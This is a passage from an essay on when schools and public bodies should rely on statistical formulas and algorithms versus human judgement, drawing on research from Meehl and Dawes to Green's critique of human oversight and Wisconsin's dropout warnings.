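Like the critics of individual justice, Schauer also argues that people who judge case by case rely on generalisations. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, illustrates this with two bail hearings. In one, the judge follows a program that uses a defendant's age, sex and alleged crime to estimate whether he will return for trial. In the other, the judge considers similar facts, along with the defendant's manner in court, work history and problems with drugs. Both judges rely on what people like the defendant tend to do. The main difference, in Chiao's view, is that researchers have tested the program's generalisations, whereas the judge's come from personal experience.

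In *Can Stereotyping, and Profiling, Ever Be Good Things?*, a review of Schauer's work, Herrington (2004) points out that customs officers relied on rules of thumb about suspicious travellers long before anyone wrote a profile down. Once the factors are on paper, anyone can ask whether each one predicts smuggling and whether using it is acceptable. A school can ask the same questions about the 65 threshold. It could admit some students who averaged between 60 and 65, see how they did, and lower the threshold if most of them coped. A teacher's unwritten sense of who is ready would be harder to test.

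Schauer's 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* gives three main reasons for relying on statistically sound generalisations, according to Stein's paper of the same name. They are often at least as accurate as individual assessments, they cost less, and people see the results as more uniform and fair. Schauer does not defend generalisations that lack evidence, and he accepts that even sound ones must sometimes give way to justice. The philosopher Wilfried Hinsch (2022) likewise thinks statistical profiling is not wrong in itself, but that an accurate profile can still place an unreasonable burden on some people.

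The argument about uniformity is strongest in a case like Priya's, where two similar students got different placements from different teachers. Under the maths rule, both Priya and Nadia would have gone into the ordinary class. That would have been wrong for Nadia and possibly for Priya, but neither would have lost her place because of who taught her. The rule creates a different inequality at its threshold, since a student with an average of 64.9 may know as much maths as one with 65.1. On Schauer's view, we must accept this inequality in order to restrain teachers, so it matters how accurate and consistent their decisions would be without the rule.

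### Formulas compared with experts

Psychologists have studied this question since 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed research comparing experts' predictions with statistical ones and found that formulas generally predicted better. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an example from the University of Oregon, where Dawes taught psychology.

In 1969, professors in the psychology department rated 111 of the graduate students it had chosen between 1964 and 1967. The scale ran from 1, for those who had dropped out in academic difficulty, to 5, for outstanding students. Dawes then checked which information from the students' applications would have predicted these ratings. He used each student's average college grade, the selectivity of the college, and the score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American admissions test.

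A formula with weights fitted to past students had a correlation of 0.38 with the professors' later ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of only 0.19. Dawes then tried a cruder formula, which put the three facts on a common scale and added them up with equal weights:

score = z(GRE) + z(grades) + z(selectivity)

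Here z is the number of standard deviations by which an applicant is above or below the average. The correlation rose to 0.48.

A person might do worse than a formula because it is hard to weigh different measures against each other by eye. Dawes describes one applicant with a GRE score of 750 and an average grade of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. Few people could say whether 70 GRE points make up for 0.4 of a grade. A formula can compare them by adding up how far each applicant is from the average on each measure, in standard deviations. If the average applicant has a GRE score of 650 and a grade of 3.5, and the standard deviations are 75 and 0.25, the first applicant scores 1.33 − 0.8, or about 0.5, and the second scores 0.4 + 0.8, or 1.2. The formula clearly favours the second if their colleges are equally selective. Weighting the measures equally, as here, can also beat fitting the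 weights to past cases, because fitted weights are unreliable unless there are many cases. Dawes recommends at least 15 or 20 for each fact in the formula.

The Oregon result is weaker evidence against the committee than it first appears. Because the committee had changed its rating scale, Dawes could test its ratings on only 23 students, so few that the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.5. The data also leave out everyone the committee rejected, so the result doesn't reflect how well it screened out applicants who would have failed.

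Better evidence comes from studies that built formulas from experts' own judgements. At the University of Illinois, psychology students read ten facts about each of a group of graduate students and predicted their first-year grades. Researchers then worked out how much weight each judge had typically given to each fact, and used those weights to make the predictions again. Every judge did worse than the formula based on his or her own judgements. The formula used the same facts as the judge, but did better because it weighted them the same way each time, whereas a judge may give a fact more weight on one day than on another.

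Dawes still saw a role for experts, because he thought people were good at knowing what to look for, though bad at combining what they found. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and recorded what they saw. Their overall judgement of the disease's severity did not predict how long patients would live, but a formula that used the features they had recorded did. For a school, this would mean that teachers should record what they observe, such as whether a student can solve problems without help, and that a formula should turn the observations into a decision.

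Later reviews support Meehl, although the average advantage of formulas is modest. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies. According to a summary of the same research quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, experts did better in no more than 5% of 136 studies. In about half or more of the studies, then, neither method had a clear advantage. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

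Because a formula is usually cheaper than an expert, it is often worth using even when it is only as accurate. But Dawes's claim is about studies in which the person and the formula had "the same codable input variables", meaning facts that someone could turn into numbers. An official with a file has only such facts, but Nadia's teacher also knew about the hospital. Even Meehl allowed that a person might know of something decisive that the formula left out, such as a broken leg. Few of these studies were about teachers. They give a school good reason to distrust an overall impression formed from marks and test scores, but less reason to distrust new information.

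### Differences between judges

The Illinois study suggests that inconsistency accounts for part of experts' poor performance. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted differences between judgements that should be the same. In one of their examples, executives at an insurance company expected two underwriters pricing the same customer to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

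Kahneman and his co-authors separate noise from bias, which is error in the same direction. If each error is squared and the results averaged, then

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a group of examiners marks essays 2 points too high on average, and their marks for the same essay have a standard deviation of 6 points. Their mean squared error is 4 + 36, or 40. A program that marks every essay exactly 5 points too low has no noise, so its mean squared error is 25. By this measure the program is better, although it is more biased, because most of the examiners' error comes from the variation in their marks.

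A university could improve human judgement by having two examiners mark each essay independently and averaging their marks. By the same arithmetic, the noise term would fall from 36 to 18 and the total error to 22, which is lower than the program's. Averaging does not reduce bias, however, and running the program a second time would not help if it gave the same mark again, as two of the models in OpRaise's study nearly always did.

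Some differences between teachers are legitimate. If one teacher gives a discouraged pupil a puzzle and another gives her ten more fractions questions, they may disagree about what education is for, as Biesta would point out. But two examiners who give the same script a B and a D cannot both be right. The argument from noise therefore applies mainly to marks, grades and admissions decisions, where the same work should get the same result whoever judges it.

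### When experience can be trusted

People who defend teachers' judgement can reply that some experts see what others miss. Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often right. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they tried to explain why their conclusions differed so much, and agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain regular clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess players meet both conditions, but professional stock pickers generally don't, because share prices are too hard to predict from the information available.

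Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to skill, because people can feel just as sure in a field where no real skill is possible. A professional may have skill in one part of the job and none in another, and this seems particularly true of teaching.

A teacher who explains fractions to a pupil finds out within minutes whether the explanation worked, and she may get this kind of feedback thousands of times a year. This is good practice for deciding what the pupil should try next. She gets much less practice at predicting exam grades. She might make 60 predictions a year, and by the time she learns the results she may have forgotten her reasons for each one. An exam result also depends partly on which questions come up, and no teacher can foresee that.

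Placement decisions are even harder to learn from, because a teacher who keeps a student out of advanced maths never learns how that student would have done there. She could overlook the same sort of student for her whole career without seeing any evidence of a mistake. This weakens Aristotle's advice to respect the opinions of experienced people even when they cannot prove them, because experience is a reason to trust a teacher's judgement only where she has had a chance to find out that she was wrong.

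### How teachers' estimates compare with exam results

English schools have long estimated students' A-level grades before the exams, so researchers can check the estimates against the results. In a 2005 study, Dhillon did this for 60,824 estimates in chemistry, English literature, history, mathematics and psychology. *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* reprints the figures. The estimates were right in 49% of cases, too high in 36% and too low in 15%. They were within one grade 91% of the time, similar to the rate Ofqual later reported for its 2020 model in most subjects.

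The errors depended strongly on how well the student did. At the time, A was the top grade, so nobody who got an A could have had an estimate that was too high.

| Grade awarded | Entries | Estimate too high | Estimate right | Estimate too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13,077 | – | 81% | 19% |
| B | 13,471 | 29% | 50% | 21% |
| C | 14,088 | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| D | 11,097 | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| E | 6,375 | 63% | 34% | 3% |
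| Ungraded | 2,716 | 86% | 14% | – |

Teachers' estimates were too generous on average, but on Dhillon's figures, lowering every estimate by one grade would have reduced the share of correct estimates from 49% to 29%, because more estimates were already correct than were one grade too high. A useful correction needs more information, such as a school's past results or the student's earlier grades, but using that information creates other problems for atypical students, as it did in 2020.

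Estimates look less accurate when they cover a student's whole set of A levels. In Gill and Benton's study of 2014 A levels, also reprinted by Ofqual, the forecast points total was exactly right for 23% of students, too high for 57% and too low for 20%. Predictions for university applications seem to be more generous still. Stratton and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Gill Wyness in which 75% of applicants had predictions too high across their best three A levels. They suggest that teachers may want to encourage students or keep their options open, and that teachers lose nothing by predicting too high. Such predictions may be deliberately optimistic, which would make them a poor test of how well teachers can judge.

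A prediction that is too low can harm a student more than one that is too high. Gill Wyness found that students whose teachers had predicted too little were more likely to go to universities for which they were overqualified. In *Minority Report* (2020), Richard Murphy and Wyness found that disadvantaged students as a whole were more likely to get predictions that were too high, because they had lower results on average and teachers are most generous to students with low results. But among students who went on to get high grades, those from disadvantaged backgrounds were more likely than others to get predictions that were too low.

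This finding does not show that teachers were prejudiced, though some may have been. Disadvantaged students get top grades less often, so a teacher who is unsure about one of them may reasonably predict a B, based on similar students she has taught. That prediction will be wrong for those who get an A. A formula fitted to past results could make the same mistake for the same reason, and would do so every time. A school needs better evidence about each student to identify those who will get an A, whether a person or a formula makes the prediction.

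### Students whom teachers and parents missed

A test given to every student is one way to get that evidence. David Card and Laura Giuliano studied its effect in *Universal Screening Increases the Representation of Low-Income and Minority Students in Gifted Education* (2016). In a large Florida school district, children qualified for gifted programmes through an IQ test. Until 2005, a child usually took that test only if a parent or teacher suggested it. The district then began giving every second-grader, aged about seven, a short reasoning test that used shapes rather than words. Children who scored above a cutoff then took the IQ test.

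The district kept the same IQ thresholds, 130 for most children and 116 for those who were poor or still learning English. According to the 2015 version of the study, the share of disadvantaged students identified as gifted still rose by 180%, with increases of 130% among Hispanic students and 80% among Black students. The starting figures were small, but these children had met the district's standard all along and had never had the chance to show it. Parents and teachers had also referred girls too rarely. When the district later cut the screening to save money, the old gaps returned.

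The Florida teachers had known these children for months, while the short test used only their answers. The test still found students the teachers had missed, because every child took it. Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain this, since teachers had never received feedback about children they did not refer. Parents also had an influence, since confident, well-informed parents are more likely to ask for a test.

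The screening replaced one human decision, about which children should get a closer look, but a psychologist still gave the IQ test. It was also limited by what its two tests measured. A test of shapes would not have helped a child whose talent was for writing stories.

In a second study, *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (2021), Peter Bergman, Elizabeth Kopko and Julio Rodriguez tested a formula directly at seven community colleges in New York State. The colleges had been using a placement test to decide whether new students could start ordinary courses in maths and English or must first take remedial ones, which cost money but do not count towards a degree. The researchers built algorithms that combined the test scores with other information, chiefly high-school grades, to predict whether each student would pass the ordinary course.

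The researchers then randomly assigned more than 12,000 students to placement by the algorithm or by the existing test. The algorithm put substantially more students into ordinary courses, particularly in English. The pass rate in those courses did not fall, which suggests that the extra students were ready for them. For most comparisons between demographic groups, the algorithm also narrowed the gaps in placement and in how many remedial courses students took. The researchers concluded that the savings to students more than covered the colleges' costs.

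Because the study randomly assigned students, it is stronger evidence than a comparison of one year with the next. But the algorithm replaced a test and a cutoff, so the result shows that one rule was better than another. It does not directly show whether the algorithm would have done better than an experienced adviser. The improvement also depended largely on high-school grades, which sum up the judgements of many teachers over several years. This fits Dawes's account well, because each teacher judged work she had seen and the formula combined the judgements.

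### A test that can only raise a recommendation

The Netherlands combines teachers' judgement with a test when pupils move into separate secondary school tracks at about age 12. The tracks range from vocational education to a six-year course that prepares pupils for university. Each pupil's primary school recommends a track based on what teachers have seen over several years, and pupils also take a national transition test.

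Since the 2023–24 school year, schools have given a provisional recommendation before the pupil takes the test. If the result points to a higher track, the school must raise its recommendation unless it can give reasons why this would not be in the pupil's interest. If the result points to a lower track, the recommendation stays the same. Previously, a school had to reconsider after a higher result but was freer to keep its original recommendation. In Schauer's terms, the new rule makes the test result a presumption, but only when it favours the pupil.

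If a school always accepts the higher of the teachers' recommendation and the test result, it can place fewer pupils too low but more too high than if it used only one of them. Suppose a pupil belongs on a middle track. Her teachers' recommendation and the test result each have a 70% chance of being right, a 15% chance of being too low and a 15% chance of being too high, and their errors are independent. She is placed too low only if both are too low, which has a probability of 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%. She is placed too high if either is too high, which has a probability of 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. Her chance of being placed on the right track is still 70%.

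On these numbers, the Dutch rule does not change how many pupils get the right track, but it replaces most of the errors that place pupils too low with errors that place them too high. That is an improvement if pupils who start too high can move down later with little harm, and those who start too low rarely move up. It would make things worse if many pupils spent years failing in classes that were too hard for them. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a pupil who struggles with written Dutch may do badly both in class and on the test. Taking the higher result would then help her less than calculated.

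England used the same principle in August 2020, when it gave students the higher of two grades, and top grades rose sharply. The Dutch rule has an advantage over that decision because pupils sit a test, which gives the school new evidence about each of them. The Dutch rule also lets the teacher object if she can explain her reasons.

### Exam results as the disputed standard

Most of the evidence for formulas measures success by a later test, grade or rating. Defenders of human judgement can object that whether these are the right measures is itself in dispute. Stratton and colleagues point out that teachers and exams may measure slightly different things. An exam partly measures how good a student is at taking exams, whereas a teacher may consider the quality of the student's work over two years. If a student understands chemistry well but panics in exams, her teacher might estimate an A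 and she might get a C. The estimate would count as an error in Dhillon's table, even though the teacher may have judged her understanding of chemistry correctly.

The Oregon study has a similar problem, since it counted a student as successful if professors rated her highly. If the professors had underrated women, a formula that predicted their ratings perfectly would have done the same. Fitting the weights more carefully would have made the formula better at reproducing the professors' prejudice. Applying this unfair standard consistently would spread its effects to every applicant.

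The strength of this objection depends on what the teacher was trying to do. In 2020 Ofqual asked schools for the grade each student would have got in the exam, so if exams had taken place, the results would have been a fair test of the schools' answers. Exam results are also a fair test of the grades teachers predict for university applications. A teacher who thinks exams undervalue a student may be right, but that is a different question from what grade the student would get. The objection is stronger when exam results are used to judge decisions about teaching or about who would benefit from a harder course.

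When teachers disagree with an exam, the disagreement alone does not show that the teachers are right. Researchers need to check both against a result that neither produced, such as how students do in the next course. Bergman and his colleagues came close to this by comparing pass rates, though lecturers' marking decides who passes. Card and Giuliano relied on an IQ test, which will make their study less convincing to critics of such tests. But the Florida schools had already adopted that test as their standard, and their teachers and parents were overlooking children who met it, which nobody had intended.

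Another reply is that, even if we accept the exam as the standard, it matters which students bear the errors. Suppose a formula and a group of teachers each place 1,000 students, 50 of whom are atypical. The formula is right for 80% of the ordinary students and 20% of the atypical ones, or 760 + 10 = 770 students. The teachers are right for 70% of both groups, or 700 students. A study like those Meehl reviewed would correctly find that the formula was better overall, but replacing the teachers with it would reduce an atypical student's chance of the right placement from 70% to 20%.

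A supporter of consistent rules can answer that the formula correctly places 95 more ordinary students, who matter too and outnumber the 25 atypical students who lose out. This is a serious answer, because a wrong placement can harm an ordinary student just as much. But the two kinds of error may build up differently over a school career. If four teachers judge a student independently and each has a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that all four are wrong is less than 1%. If four programs share an assumption that is false for that student, they may all be wrong for the same reason. Her records will then support one another, and a fifth program that uses them will be even more likely to place her too low.

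## The case for changing the system instead of reviewing its outputs

When four programs place a student too low because they share a false assumption, a teacher who overrides one of them corrects one placement. The assumption stays in all four programs and affects similar students later. Some critics therefore want institutions to spend less effort reviewing results and more effort deciding what a program should do and whether to use one at all.

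Suppose a school has 30 places for after-school tutoring, and a program offers them to the pupils whose predicted exam marks fall just below a pass. A teacher who reviews the list may notice that the program used an out-of-date test result for one boy, and give him a place. But she cannot change the program's purpose, which is to raise the school's pass rate, so pupils far below a pass still get no help. She cannot change its use of predicted exam marks as a proxy for how much a pupil would gain from tutoring. She also cannot add a 31st place, so another pupil has to lose a place to the boy.

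The critics add that the teacher's review may do harm. Parents might object if a computer alone decided who got tutoring, but accept the same list if the school told them a teacher checked it.

### Proof before use

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes this argument about public bodies in general. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, 14 stress that officials can use their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. His argument against relying on such policies has five steps:

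1. Governments adopt algorithms because they expect them to be more accurate and consistent than officials, but they also worry about errors, bias and rigidity.
2. To deal with these worries, they have an official check the algorithm's decisions.
3. Officials usually cannot do this well.
4. The check therefore leaves the faults in place but makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt algorithms they should have rejected.
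5. Even a perfect check would not help if the algorithm served an unjust purpose, and it would make the algorithm harder to oppose.

Green concludes that an institution should have to justify an algorithm before using it, and should not count human review as a safeguard unless it has evidence that the review works.

Step 3 depends largely on measurements of what people do when they can override an algorithm, but Green also gives a general argument for it. An agency buys a program because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to notice when it is wrong. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one. This reasoning applies well to an official who has only a student's file, but less well to Nadia's teacher. She knew about the hospital visits, which were not in the program's data, so she did not need to predict better than the program in general.

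Green also finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consult a program that predicts reoffending, as long as its score did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that may not change any. A school faces the same difficulty if it reassures parents that its placement program merely "informs" teachers.

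If staff often need to override a program because it is unreliable, Green thinks the institution should improve it or stop using it. He recommends the same when a program ignores something essential. That seems too quick for a case like Nadia's, since no set of fields could cover every circumstance that might matter. But Green allows for such cases by making the program's role depend on how much discretion the decision requires:

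| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows it helps | People alone |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows it helps |

Adding up marks on a multiple-choice test requires almost no discretion, so a school can leave it to a well-tested program, but deciding whether to expel a student requires a lot of discretion.

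Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, Green would make it publish a report showing that:

- the use does not violate basic rights, which no amount of accuracy could excuse
- the decision does not need more discretion than the algorithm's role would allow
- tests have found the algorithm accurate and fair at this particular task, and outsiders can inspect its code and training data
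- experiments, usually first with volunteers and then with the staff who would use it, suggest that people make better decisions with it
- the agency will keep monitoring it, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, already reviews surveillance technology in a similar way. A single school could not run all these tests, but an exam board or a state education department could.

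Green would leave most decisions with people until someone shows that an algorithm helps. This is safe only if people were already deciding well. In Florida, teachers and parents had overlooked gifted children for years, and nobody had required them to prove that their referrals worked. Green says an institution can reject an algorithm without keeping its current practice, but it should still test that practice as strictly as the program that might replace it.

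### Blame for the nearest person

Green also objects that oversight moves responsibility from the people who chose an algorithm to the people who operate it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, the nearest human operator takes the blame instead of the technology. Elish's examples, according to the columnist's blog Memex, include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Air France pilots and the safety driver in a self-driving Uber car.

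Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had put an unreliable system into use.

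A teacher who signs off 240 placements could end up in the same position as the officers. If the program puts Nadia in the wrong class, the head teacher can say that the teacher had the final say. How much blame the teacher deserves depends on whether she had the time, information and authority to correct the result. If she knew about the hospital, had the power to move Nadia and signed anyway, she would deserve some of it. If she had only a minute for each student, the head teacher would deserve more.

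### Equal scores, unequal histories

Better testing would expose many inaccurate algorithms, but an accurate one can also be unjust. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, start from the principle that a fair procedure treats like cases alike. Their main example is a mortgage lender whose program accurately predicts which applicants will fail to repay. One applicant is a single mother whose career has gaps because she could not find affordable childcare. Another has the same predicted risk but has suffered no comparable disadvantage. The program treats them identically because it cannot represent why each is a risk. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that this breaks the principle because the applicants differ in a morally relevant way.

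Injustice here is a confounder, a hidden cause of both the model's input data and the outcome it predicts. If poor districts cannot recruit enough maths teachers, the shortage lowers pupils' test marks and their later results in advanced maths. The marks will predict those results accurately for as long as the shortage lasts, so checking the model's accuracy will not reveal any problem.

Removing facts such as race from the data rarely solves the problem, because other facts carry the same information. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach point out that even a neighbourhood's average temperature can indicate race in the United States. Areas where lenders once refused loans to Black residents now tend to have more paving and fewer trees, which makes them hotter. Removing race also makes it harder for staff to see how much injustice has affected a result. Including race and sex in the model helps, but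 their effects do not simply add up, because a Black woman may face obstacles that neither Black men nor white women face.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach therefore place duties on the people who use an algorithm's output. These users must avoid "doxastic negligence", which means deciding how to treat someone based only on that output. A teacher would have to ask whether there are options the program does not offer, whether a mistake would harm this student more than another, and whether her own biases might be affecting her. If she is unsure how far injustice has held the student back, she should give the student the benefit of the doubt while she finds out more.

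Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that this much caution need not stop people from deciding, because they can act while treating their decisions as open to revision. A school could let a student start in the advanced class and review her place after half a term.

The argument is less convincing for some decisions than for others, because whether two students are alike depends on what the school is deciding. Suppose Leila and Tom both average 60, and neither can do algebra. Leila's school had no permanent maths teacher for a year, while Tom had a good teacher but did no work. They are alike if the school is deciding who can follow the advanced course next week, and Leila could fail it if she were admitted without extra help. But Leila has a stronger claim than Tom to free catch-up lessons.

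Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach require a kind of deliberation that Green doubts front-line staff can do reliably. A school could reduce this tension by doing much of the deliberation once, when it writes the rules for catch-up lessons. Leila would then get her lessons even if her teacher never asked why her marks were low.

### The same error at every institution

The number of institutions that share a fault also matters. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, begin by claiming that an arbitrary decision does not in itself wrong the person it affects. By "arbitrary" they mean made by a method that serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces will miss good workers, but in Creel and Hellman's view she does not owe it to applicants to pursue her own interests efficiently. She would wrong them if she discriminated by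 race, and might wrong them if she broke a promise about how she would choose.

If all employers use the same software, however, the shoelace rule shuts a rejected applicant out of a whole field of work. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even a rule that helps employers find good workers may not be justified if it excludes the same people everywhere.

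The first half of this argument does not apply well to schools. A public school exists to serve its students, and it tells them what standard they must meet, so a teacher who gives an arbitrary grade wrongs the student even if no other teacher would do the same. The second half applies better. If one teacher underrates a student because she writes in short, plain sentences, the student may get a fairer teacher next year or at another school. If every school uses a marking program that underrates such writing, she cannot escape it.

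Buying programs from different companies may not help, because programs trained on the same data can share the same faults. Creel and Hellman describe a competition in which rival teams trained image-recognition programs on the same collection of photographs. Many of the winning programs picked up similar quirks from the photographs. OpRaise's results suggest that essay marking may have a similar problem, since the marks from three companies' models agreed with one another much more closely than with the examiners' marks.

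Creel and Hellman propose choosing at random between models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose there are three such models, and only one of them would wrongly reject a particular student. She applies to ten colleges. If they all use that model, she gets ten rejections. If each college independently picks one of the three at random, the chance that all ten reject her is

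(1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 59,000

The colleges make about as many mistakes overall, but the mistakes no longer all fall on the same students.

This remedy works when a student has several chances, but she receives a final exam grade only once, and every university relies on it. Picking the marking model at random would add luck to her grade without giving her another attempt. Universities could help her more by considering other evidence, so that one wrong grade does not decide every application.

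### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Dropout prediction is a good test of the case for changing the system, because researchers have asked both how accurate the predictions are and whether schools need them. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines both questions, and whether the predictions had helped anyone.

The researchers studied the state's green, yellow and red labels using records of about 215,000 eighth-graders whose later graduation they could check. The labels helped predict who would graduate on time. Nearly 97% of students with a green label did, compared with 83% with a yellow label and fewer than 70% with a red one.

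The scores behind the labels had an error that no counsellor could have found by reviewing one student's file. Among students who actually had an 80% chance of graduating on time, white students scored around 0.35 and other students closer to 0.6. Both groups got a red label, but a counsellor who started with the lowest scores would help the white students first. The error shows up only when someone compares thousands of scores with students' later graduation records, and the state could then correct it for everyone by adjusting the scale.

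To find out whether the labels had helped students, Perdomo and colleagues used a method called regression discontinuity. The state added a margin of about 0.03 to each score and gave a red label if the total, u, was below 0.785. A student with a score of 0.754 got a red label, while one with 0.756 got a yellow one. Two such students are almost the same, so if those just below the boundary graduated more often, the likely cause was the label and whatever help followed. The effect the researchers wanted to estimate was

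τ = E[Y(red) − Y(yellow) | u = 0.785]

Here Y is 1 if a student graduates on time and 0 if not, and E means the average. The researchers fitted a straight line to the results on each side of the boundary and measured the gap between the two lines at the boundary. A red label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the labels may have helped a good deal or not at all. The method also provides little evidence about the students at greatest risk, whose scores were far below the boundary.

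If the effect was weak, the predictions may not be the reason. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state did not tell schools what to do about the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. Warnings may have more effect when schools act on them. Perdomo and colleagues report that in a trial of another system in 73 Midwestern schools, chronic absence fell slightly after a year but other outcomes did not change. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) describes the same research more favourably, saying it also found evidence of fewer failed courses.

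Perdomo and colleagues also found that a model could predict dropout well from facts about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and share of poor students. Adding each student's own test scores, absences and disciplinary record improved the predictions only slightly. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

Even that slight improvement may not produce more graduates. Suppose a mentoring programme has 1,000 places and raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for anyone who is not already very likely to graduate. Choosing by individual scores might select 1,000 students with an average chance of 65%, while choosing by school might select 1,000 with an average of 72%. Either way, about 50 more students would graduate. These numbers are invented, but Perdomo and colleagues make the same assumption about who benefits. If mentoring did much more for the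 students least likely to graduate, individual scores would be more useful.

Choosing by school would also let the state help students without labelling them. Kennise Perry, who attended schools in Milwaukee and thought they had probably considered her high risk, objected to the labels themselves. "You're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them," she told The Markup. A more accurate score would not answer this complaint. Writing about criminal justice, *Algorithmic fairness category error* distinguishes the complaint that a system treats some defendants worse than others from the complaint that it fails to give any defendant what the state owes them. Adjusting Wisconsin's scale would address the first kind of complaint, but Perry's is closer to the second.

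Later theoretical work supports spending more on help. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses Wisconsin as one of its examples. In its mathematical model, expanding the capacity to help people does more good than improving predictions, unless the predictions explain almost none or almost all of the differences in outcomes. For the school with 30 tutoring places, this would usually favour paying for more places over improving the ranking, though the school would still have to compare the costs.

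The Wisconsin findings may not apply everywhere. A student's school predicts so much there because the state's school districts are highly segregated, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same of a place like New York City. Choosing by school would also overlook some atypical students, such as a girl close to dropping out of a prosperous school where nearly everyone graduates. She would get no help, although her absences might have shown that she needed it.

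### Students who cannot wait for a redesign

The main reply to the critics is that every design will fail some students, as the girl at the prosperous school illustrates. Creel and Hellman themselves accept that any system will misjudge some qualified people. A school that moved all its effort from reviewing results to improving its programs would have nothing to offer the students who were still misjudged.

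Redesign can also come too late. Amina needed the right chemistry grade in August 2020 to get into university that autumn, and a better model the following year would not have helped her. Green's procedure of reports, experiments and public approval could easily take longer than the five months between the cancellation of England's exams and results day.

A system can sometimes be changed quickly. Ofqual replaced its whole method of awarding grades within a week of the A-level results, which helped far more students than individual appeals could have in that time. The International Baccalaureate changed its rule the same month and raised grades that a second examiner would have left unchanged. Both could act quickly because nobody's grade went down. Lowering some students' grades to correct others' would have been much harder after the results were out.

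Green objects to using human review as an excuse for a bad algorithm, but he does not want institutions to abandon it either. Reviews can show an institution what to redesign, as when the International Baccalaureate changed its rule after requests from schools. Suppose a school records the reason for every override, and 30 of its 40 overrides in a year concern students who joined after the autumn tests. The school should change how the program treats late arrivals, which would also help those whose teachers did not notice a problem. The other ten overrides may have unrelated reasons, such as a father's stroke or a flooded home, and those students would still need someone to look at their results.

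## The case for sending only some decisions to people

Paul Meehl, the psychologist who favoured formulas over experts in his 1954 review, also gave an example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula uses a man's age, job and personality to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, she should expect him to stay at home, however good the formula's record is.

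This override is justified because the observer is sure of the fact, the formula leaves it out, and it makes the outcome almost certain. A weaker fact would not be enough. If the man merely looked tired, his chance of going might fall from 90% to 75%, and the formula's prediction would still be more likely right than wrong.

Meehl thought facts as decisive as a broken leg were rare in psychology. A clinician who departs from a formula usually relies on an impression of the patient or a theory about them, and both are less certain. Meehl expected that people free to make exceptions would make too many. By his standard, Nadia's hospital visits alone would not justify moving her into advanced maths, but her teacher's observations of her algebra might.

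A school could therefore let an algorithm make most decisions and send a person only those where she is likely to know or notice something important, though the hard part is choosing which ones to send.

### Programs that report to teachers

Baker (2016), in *Stupid Tutoring Systems, Intelligent Humans*, divides the work between programs and teachers by the kind of decision. Researchers had spent decades building tutoring programs that could respond to boredom or hold a conversation, but he noticed that the most widely used programs were much simpler. He suggests that keeping them simple may be a good approach. A simple program can handle routine practice and collect information for a teacher, who decides what to do about it.

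His main example is ASSISTments, which sets maths problems, offers fixed hints and moves a pupil on after three right answers in a row. The next morning, teachers can see which problems their pupils got wrong, and they often change the day's lesson as a result. Course Signals, a system from Purdue University, predicts which students may fail, gives instructors the reasons and suggests what to write to those students. Instructors decide whether to follow the suggestions.

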